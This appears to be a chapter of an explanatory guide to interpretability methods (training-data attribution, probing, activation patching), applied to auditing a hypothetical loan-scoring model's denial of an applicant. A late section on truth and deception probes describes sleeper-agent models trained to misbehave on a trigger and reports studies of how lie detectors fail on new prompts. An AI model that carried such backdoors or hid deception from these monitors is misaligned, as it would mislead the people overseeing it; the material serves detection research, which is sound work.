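Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the question of retraining. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the query's loss fell each time the training run used *z*. A step on *z* with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), which lowers the query's loss by roughly η times the dot product of the two gradients. Replaying every step is impractical, so in practice TracIn uses saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

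TracIn(*z*, *q*) = sum over checkpoints of η × ∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*q*)

With two checkpoints, a learning rate of 0.1 at both, and dot products of 3 and −1, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2. The score is positive, so on balance *z* made the answer more likely. Pruthi and colleagues call a text with a positive score a "proponent" and one with a negative score an "opponent".

In the ideal version, the scores of all training texts add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training, much as Integrated Gradients scores add up to the gap from the baseline. This requires plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. The checkpoint version gives a score to any text, including one that was never in the training data, so a high score is not evidence that the model saw the text.

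### K-FAC and TrackStar

TracIn needs no Hessian, but it loses information by ignoring curvature. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two small matrices, one for the activations that enter it and one for the gradients that flow back to its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion.

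*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply a refined version of the method, EK-FAC, to language models of 810 million parameters or more. Because it analyzed pretrained models, its results concerned which texts helped make a model able to produce a response before further training. They did not explain why the finished assistant gave one response rather than another. Tracing a chatbot's decision to its pretraining data still has this limitation.

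*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that makes it feasible to search the whole corpus. TrackStar compresses each text's gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, so that it can be stored once and reused for every query. The method estimates curvature from the compressed gradients and reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, plain gradient products put a sentence stating the right fact in the top ten for 11% of facts. Scaling the gradients raised this to 36%, and the full method reached 50%.

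They then searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which required an 87-terabyte index. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 85% of facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But one further training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25. Passages that make a model more likely to give an answer often don't state that answer. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top result was a biography of another man called Alemayehu, so the model may have based its answer on the name.

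### Corpora with a property removed

If a text can influence a model's answer without stating the fact, it is hard to tell whether a tracing method that picks such a text has found a subtle influence or made a mistake. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built a test where the source of the influence is known. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences evidently made the difference on these items, so a good method should rank them highly.

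The models were of the GPT-2 type, with up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text. The researchers compared K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim, a simplified TracIn that uses only the final checkpoint. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect twin. With the best method, the share of the top ten that contained the property was:

| Property | Share of top ten |
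|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where the keyword alone reveals the answer. For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

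The figures for facts may be low because the methods miss the real sources, or because the models learned the facts partly from indirect evidence. Indirect evidence explains at least part of the result, since removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-covered facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. Influence scores also vary between training runs, and each model was trained only once.

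Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ruled out indirect evidence by teaching a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts. In one task, which resembles a simple administrative decision, the model learns made-up rules that send an item to one queue or another depending on a single attribute. No standard gradient method found more than 32% of the documents that taught the rule. On the other task, EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45% as the number of documents teaching each fact rose from 1 to 50.

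Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. Its gradient at each token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. When a model has learned a rule well enough to predict the decisive word with 99% confidence, this factor reduces the word's weight to 1%, and noise from the rest of the document outweighs it. Removing the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens improved the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. An uninformative ranking from a standard tool therefore does not mean that the training data had no influence.

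### Form over content

Gradient-based rankings of training examples can also look informative when they reflect the format of the examples rather than their content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, yes or no, and multiple choice, and compared the gradients of the resulting datasets. Different tasks in the same format had a gradient similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, compared with about 0 for the same questions in different kinds of format. The pattern held for models from four families and throughout training.

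This affects tools already in use, such as LESS, which selects fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. For the Carter file, the top-ranked examples might similarly be one-word classification tasks about spam or film reviews. The study covers only fine-tuning examples and plain gradient similarity, so it does not show that K-FAC has the same fault. Using the gradient of *m* should reduce the problem, since "Approve" and "Deny" have the same format.

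Wording can mislead in the same way as format. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct, then used a variant of TracIn to trace the stated probability to training texts. In OLMo2-13B, texts that merely contained words such as "confidence" tended to have more influence than texts about the question. They also found that the most influential text could suggest a different conclusion from the average of the top ten, which is a good reason not to present one striking document as the source of a decision.

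### Removing the texts and retraining

The most convincing check is to remove the top-ranked texts as a group and retrain the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in small models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They set aside all sentences that directly showed a phenomenon and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the corpus. For all 15 phenomena in each of five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of 12 points. This is good evidence that influence scores can find texts that the model learned a phenomenon from but that no keyword or grammatical rule would have picked out.

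Results for fine-tuning are less encouraging. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the behaviour more than rewriting responses in random examples did. The ranking had therefore found examples with some influence on the behaviour, but the scores did not predict the effect of removing them.

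Other methods may do better. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train the model slightly towards and away from its own output, and look for the training texts whose loss changes most. Removing those texts and retraining raised the loss on the output more than removing the texts selected by TrackStar or BM25, though they tested this on only four outputs.

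### Tracing the Carter denial

Suppose the lender traces *m* for the Carter file, and the texts near the top include news reports about crime in the district and fine-tuning examples in which loan officers rejected applicants from postcode 4170. Either group may be a source of the pattern, and the fine-tuning examples are practical to test. The developer can remove or rewrite them, repeat the fine-tuning, and run the two versions of the file again. If the postcode effect of 1.1 shrinks by more than it does after the same change to random examples, the rejected applications probably helped cause it.

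The ranking cannot explain why the model denied Carter, because the same texts shaped its response to every applicant from the district, including those it approved. The ranking also does not show whether the postcode or the debt ratio decided this case, or how the model combined them.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could abuse the choice of method by picking whichever one supports the claim they want to make about the data. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing any results, and report its results alongside those of a keyword search.

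All of this requires the model's weights and its training data, which an outside auditor may not get. Xia and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo models because their training data is public. With the weights alone, an auditor could still score texts of their own choosing, but the scores would show only what the model might learn from those texts and wouldn't identify the training examples it learned from.

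## Probing for what information the model holds

A model trained on many reports about postcode 4170 may have learned the district's racial makeup. To test whether this information is available while the model scores the Carter file, researchers train a probe to predict it from the model's activations.

### Training a probe

Suppose a lender has 4,000 past applications. An analyst labels each application 1 if most residents of its postcode are Black, according to census figures, and 0 otherwise. The analyst runs every application through the model and saves one activation from each run, such as the residual stream after layer 16 at the final colon. The analyst then trains the probe on these activations and labels, keeping the model's weights fixed.

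Most probes are logistic regressions. The version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use is

P(label is 1) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation in the training data, and *w* is a vector of weights that training adjusts to fit the predictions to the labels. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If activations had only two entries, the Carter file might have *h* = (1.5, 4), with *μ* = (1, 1) and *w* = (2, −0.2). The dot product would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, and the probe would give a 60% probability that the district is majority-Black.

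The vector *w* is a direction in activation space. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation of the files labelled 0 from the average of those labelled 1. If these averages are (0, 1) and (2, 1), the difference-of-means direction is (2, 0), and the Carter file scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1.0, which puts it on the majority-Black side. This method needs very little data, but it ignores how the entries vary together. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared ways of separating true statements from false ones. Logistic regression was among the most accurate, and difference of means did reasonably well.

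The last step is to test the probe on new files. Many studies report the AUROC, the probability that a random file with the property scores higher than a random file without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. New files from the same lender are an easy test, so it is much better to use files from another lender, with postcodes that never occurred in training.

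### Layer, token position and wording

Probes at two layers can both be nearly perfect on the same kind of statement but detect different properties. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onwards separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They had probably learned something like whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. For arithmetic, truth became decodable only in later layers. An analyst should therefore probe every layer and choose between them using data that differs from the training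 data.

Researchers often probe the last token, because attention lets that position collect information from the whole text. The choice of position changes what a result means. If a probe succeeds at the postcode token, this suggests that the model recognises the district, while success at the final colon shows that the information has reached the position where the model computes its verdict. Researchers can also pool the activations, usually by averaging them across all tokens. Averaging can catch information whose position is unknown, but it mixes one informative token with dozens of others. Using a trained probe in a different setting is risky. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), several truth probes did worse on all tokens than on the last one.

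The wording of the prompts matters just as much for difference-of-means directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for whether a model can tell it is being tested. These probes subtract activations on prompts that sound like ordinary use from activations on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, which gave 36 directions per model. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the wordings differed. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the wording. Details that papers rarely report, such as whether whitespace tokens are left out before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores.

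### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has thousands of weights of its own, so it can memorise. If the same postcodes occur in the training and test files, it could learn a separate answer for each postcode even if the model represented nothing about them except which postcode is which. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity. For the loan files, the analyst would toss a coin for each postcode, give every file from that postcode the resulting label, and train an identical probe on these random labels. The model cannot have learned the coin tosses, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

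selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels and 80% on the random ones has a selectivity of 15 points. Memorising could have taken the probe to 80%, so its 95% is less impressive than a comparison with the 50% expected from guessing suggests, though more than 15 points of its accuracy may still be genuine. Testing on postcodes the probe has never seen removes this particular worry, because memorised answers are useless there.

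Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

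Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to design a control for a property of a whole text, where there is no word to attach a random label to. One solution is to shuffle the labels within groups that share the feature the probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it to answer directly. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The paper's control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. An analyst could likewise shuffle labels among files with similar house prices.

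### Simple and complex probes

Hewitt and Liang's table supports using linear probes, which did almost as well as the larger ones and had less capacity to memorise. But a model may store a property in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose an activation has two entries, each +1 or −1, and the property is present when they are equal. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe cannot classify all four correctly. A probe with a small hidden layer can, and so can the model's own MLP blocks.

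*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information the activations contain. It also objects to the design of control tasks. These give each word a fixed random tag, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which rewards memorising in a way that real grammar does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds a case where selectivity would have ranked its probes in the wrong order, and questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone.

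If a probe's power is unlimited, its success becomes trivial. Hewitt and Liang note that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, it could learn the census table from the postcodes, and its success would show only that the postcode was still in the activations. Supporters of powerful probes and supporters of simple ones are partly measuring different things, since the first group wants to know whether the information is there at all and the second wants to know how easily it can be read.

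*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Sending 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe reduces this to 150 bits but takes 100 bits to describe, the total is 250. A more elaborate probe improves the result only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description. For most audits, it is enough to start with a linear probe, try a small nonlinear one if that fails, and report a control for each.

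### Reading a correlate

Even a selective probe may respond to something that is only correlated with the property. If majority-Black districts in the lender's data tend to have low house prices, a probe for race might mostly detect prices. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show how severe this problem can be in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They then trained probes to detect negation words from the model's activations.

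When negation words and contradictions were unrelated in the probe's data, it predicted whether a negation word was present with about 50% accuracy, which correctly suggested that the activations did not contain the property. As the researchers made the two coincide more often, accuracy rose, because the probe could detect contradictions and guess that a negation word was present. In another test, where the activations did contain the property, accuracy began at about 94.5% and again rose with the correlation. A higher score therefore did not show that the model represented the property better.

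Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear probe trained to put the widest possible margin between two classes may use correlates of a property even when the property itself is perfectly readable. Suppose one entry of the activation represents race and another represents house prices. Borderline majority-Black districts are at (1, 1), and a few clear-cut ones with the opposite price pattern are at (3, −1). The other districts are the mirror images, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies every district correctly, and the closest ones are a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally is also correct on every district, but all of them are 1.41 from its boundary, so training selects this second probe. It will then misclassify a new majority-Black district at (1, −2), which the first probe would have classified correctly.

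Analysts can test whether a probe relies on a correlated feature by checking it on cases where the correlation doesn't hold, such as majority-Black districts with high house prices. Kumar and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy on such cases with that of a probe trained on data without the correlation. If the first probe gets 60% and the second 90%, their spuriousness score is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. Analysts can only test for correlates that someone has thought of and labelled.

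### Reading the format of the data

A probe can also pick up differences in how researchers collected their examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lying, trained on a small Qwen model's answers about history, also had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on answers about geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Testing on other topics could not reveal this, because the two kinds of prompt stayed the same.

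Loan data can create a similar problem. If most files from majority-Black districts came from one branch, and that branch used a different form, the probe might detect the form rather than the district's racial makeup. Balancing files from majority-Black and other districts within each branch would partly fix this, and testing the probe on another lender's forms would show whether the fix had worked.

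### Information that later layers ignore

A probe can accurately detect a property in a model's activations without showing that the property affected the model's decision. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from the models' activations.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B raised a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing the features linked only to the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. But for truthfulness, the same procedure changed the next word in 25% of cases. The gap between the information a model represents and the information it uses therefore has to be measured for each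 property, by intervening on the activations rather than with a better probe.

### Predicting activations from properties

Accuracy also does not measure how prominent a property is. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) could identify the speaker from the activations of wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures do not show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

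Their encoding probe reverses the direction of prediction. It takes a list of known properties and uses a regression to predict the activation itself. The error measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the regression leaves unexplained:

unexplained variance = sum of squared errors / total sum of squares

The analyst then refits the regression, leaving out one property at a time. Suppose all the properties of a loan file together leave 40% unexplained. Without house prices the figure rises to 46%, and without racial makeup it rises to 41%. House prices then add 6 percentage points beyond what the other properties explain, and racial makeup adds 1, even if an ordinary probe predicts racial makeup with 95% accuracy. Both results are on the same scale, so the analyst can compare them directly.

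Shen and colleagues found that grammatical and lexical properties each made a distinct contribution, although the two are closely correlated. The method is useful for the problem of house prices and race, but only if the analyst's list of properties includes the correlate. It is also observational, so it does not measure a property's effect on the verdict. A property that explains 1% of the variation could determine the verdict if later layers are very sensitive to it, and one that explains 20% could have no effect.

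### Truth and deception probes on new data

For some purposes, a probe is useful whether or not the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for checking whether activations contain sensitive information, comparing layers, suggesting hypotheses for causal tests, and giving early warning. Their example of early warning is a difference-of-means probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Its developers computed the probe's direction from contrasting pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The probe detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

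An alarm has to work on cases unlike its training data, and recent tests of truth and deception probes give a mixed picture. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the prompt. In a further test, they told the model to answer in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones was:

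| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

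The existing probes in the first four rows score far below chance in the last column, which suggests that they largely detect whether an answer follows instructions. A probe built with the same method as the sleeper-agent alarm, using the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", reached only 0.549 on the original prompts.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included cases where the model was told to answer wrongly, which separated truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since they designed the data for that purpose, but its result with the character prompts is good evidence that better data can fix much of the problem. That result also means that when one truth probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a more general truth direction that the probe missed. Some correlates evidently remain unknown, because on Gemma 4 the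 "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 with the character prompts. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so someone who thinks a role-playing model isn't lying would judge some of the failures less harshly.

Other studies also find that general detectors have trouble. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on flattering lies and lies the user had asked for. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of prompt. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend first deciding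 which kind of deception matters, then building a probe for it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two probes and two other detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four were better at detecting lies requested by the prompt when the model was more capable. The researchers still conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Reading the transcript is a serious alternative to probing. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a language model acting as judge was the strongest detector overall on one benchmark, but it could not catch lies that can be recognised only by knowing what the model knew. Access to activations should help most with those lies.

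### When a probe fails

If the probe for racial makeup gets 52% accuracy on the loan files, the result shows only that this kind of probe, with this data, could not read the property at this layer and position. The lender cannot conclude from this that the model has no information about race. The information could be at the postcode token, appear in a later layer, or have a form that a linear probe cannot read. There may also have been too few files or too many wrong labels. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low accuracy does not support.

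A failed probe is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on another property. The analyst could probe for something of similar difficulty that the model clearly encodes, such as the postcode's state. If that probe reaches 95% accuracy while linear and nonlinear probes for race stay near 50% at every layer and position, the model probably holds little readable information about the district's racial makeup. The verdict could still depend on race indirectly. A model that gives lower scores to applicants from postcodes with low house prices will reject more applicants from majority-Black districts if prices there are lower, whether or not it represents who lives there.

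## Causal mediation by replacing internal states

Probes don't show whether the model uses the information they find. To test whether an internal state affects the score, researchers replace the state with its value from another run and measure how the score changes. This method is based on causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate step, called a mediator.

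### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is therefore a mediator, and there are three effects to measure:

- **Total effect.** Give the patient the drug, let them take aspirin as they please, and compare the outcome with no treatment.
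- **Direct effect.** Give the patient the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- **Indirect effect.** Withhold the drug, but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

A manufacturer that wants to remove the side effect needs to know the direct effect to predict whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin.

Nobody can measure the direct or indirect effect on one patient. A doctor would need to know how much aspirin the same person takes with and without the drug, but once a patient has taken the drug, the doctor can no longer observe that patient untreated. A randomised trial does not solve this, because its two groups contain different people. Pearl shows that researchers can estimate the average effects only under further assumptions.

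*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers can run the same text through a trained language model without an intervention, then again under any intervention they choose. They can also save an internal state from one run and insert it into another.

Let *x* be the original file, *x′* its counterfactual, and *z* a mediator such as the output of an attention head. Write *m*(*x*, *z*(*x′*)) for the score when the model reads *x* but the head has the value from the run on *x′*. The effects are then

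total effect = *m*(*x′*) − *m*(*x*)

indirect effect = *m*(*x*, *z*(*x′*)) − *m*(*x*)

direct effect = *m*(*x′*, *z*(*x*)) − *m*(*x*)

Some papers subtract in the opposite order, including the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), so it is worth checking the sign before comparing results.

### Splitting the effect of a postcode

Suppose another applicant lives in postcode 4290 and has a score of +2.0. Changing the postcode to 4170 lowers the score to −1.0, so the total effect is −3.0. An analyst suspects a particular attention head and runs the two remaining combinations of file and head:

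| | Head's value from the 4290 run | Head's value from the 4170 run |
|---|---|---|
| File with 4290 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| File with 4170 | +1.1 | −1.0 |

Replacing only the head's output lowers the score from +2.0 to +0.2, an indirect effect of −1.8. Changing the file while holding the head's output at its old value lowers the score to +1.1, a direct effect of −0.9. The two effects add up to −2.7, which leaves −0.3 of the total effect unexplained.

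The missing −0.3 is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. Switching the head's value lowers the score by 1.8 when the file has postcode 4290, but by 2.1 when it has 4170. The head therefore accounts for 60% or 70% of the total effect, depending on the starting file. Both figures are correct, so an analyst should report the starting file with the percentage. In a linear model the interaction would be zero, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

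Interaction can even account for the whole effect. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

The terms can be confusing in discrimination cases. Pearl's hiring example separates the direct influence of an applicant's sex from its influence through qualifications. In the loan example, the mediator is a part of the network, and the applicant's finances are the same in both files. An indirect effect of −1.8 therefore does not mean that the applicant's finances explain 60% of the gap.

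### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models with a study of gender bias in GPT-2. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The difference between logits, *m* = logit(he) − logit(she), rose from −1.98 to +2.57, a total effect of 4.55.

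They then left "nurse" in the text and gave individual neurons or attention heads the values they had after the gendered word. For heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads, most of them in the middle layers, had as much effect as changing all 144. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron. A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no bias, so the bias came from training.

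The heads acted largely independently. Adding up their separate effects gave nearly the same result as changing them all together, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. But the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Measuring effects as ratios may explain some of this. If ten neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they have an effect of 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. Vig and colleagues report similar findings with other measures, though, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

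### Activation patching step by step

Most researchers now call the replacement of internal states activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that, for a loan file, would work as follows:

1. Write two files that differ only in the factor under study and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
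2. Run the model on both, record the two scores, and save the activations from the run on *x′*.
3. Choose an activation, such as one head's output at the final colon.
4. Run the model on *x* again, overwrite this activation with the saved value, and let all later layers compute as usual.
5. Subtract *m*(*x*) from the new score to get the indirect effect, and divide by the total effect to get a share.
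6. Undo the replacement and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next activation.

Attention heads use information only from the current and earlier tokens, so all activations before the postcode are identical in the two runs. If there are 15 tokens from the postcode to the end of the file, testing the residual stream at each token after every layer of a 32-layer model takes 15 × 32 = 480 runs. Testing every head and neuron takes far more, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving on to smaller components. The last stage is path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another.

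In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used residual-stream patching to study what four open models do when a comment or name in a short Python program contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of programs whose versions matched token for token. Patches had an effect at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. A similar sweep over a loan file could show at which layer information about the postcode reaches the final colon.

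The best-known early application is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model usually lost the answer. In a third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run.

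Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reads the end of its name.

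The pattern may not carry over to other kinds of input. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) found it again in a model that accepts both text and speech, but the effects were much weaker and more diffuse when the prompt was spoken.

### Choices that change the result

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the original input and the counterfactual. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A counterfactual about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. In the loan example, the two districts have similar incomes, so patching will probably miss components that respond to a district's income, even if they matter a lot to other decisions.

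In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices matter. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" revealed only one of these heads. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost all the methods they tried revealed all three.

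Zhang and Nanda also repeated the causal tracing experiment with matched prompts, replacing one subject with another instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation. In the sentences about John and Mary, the name mover heads normally gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". With matched names, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the other name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks the matched inputs produced the sharper peak. They still recommend matched inputs where possible, advice that is easy to follow for loan files.

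Other researchers replace activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument that both methods take the model too far from activations it could produce. Replacing an activation with zeros also removes information that both files share, so a large effect does not show that the component responds to the postcode.

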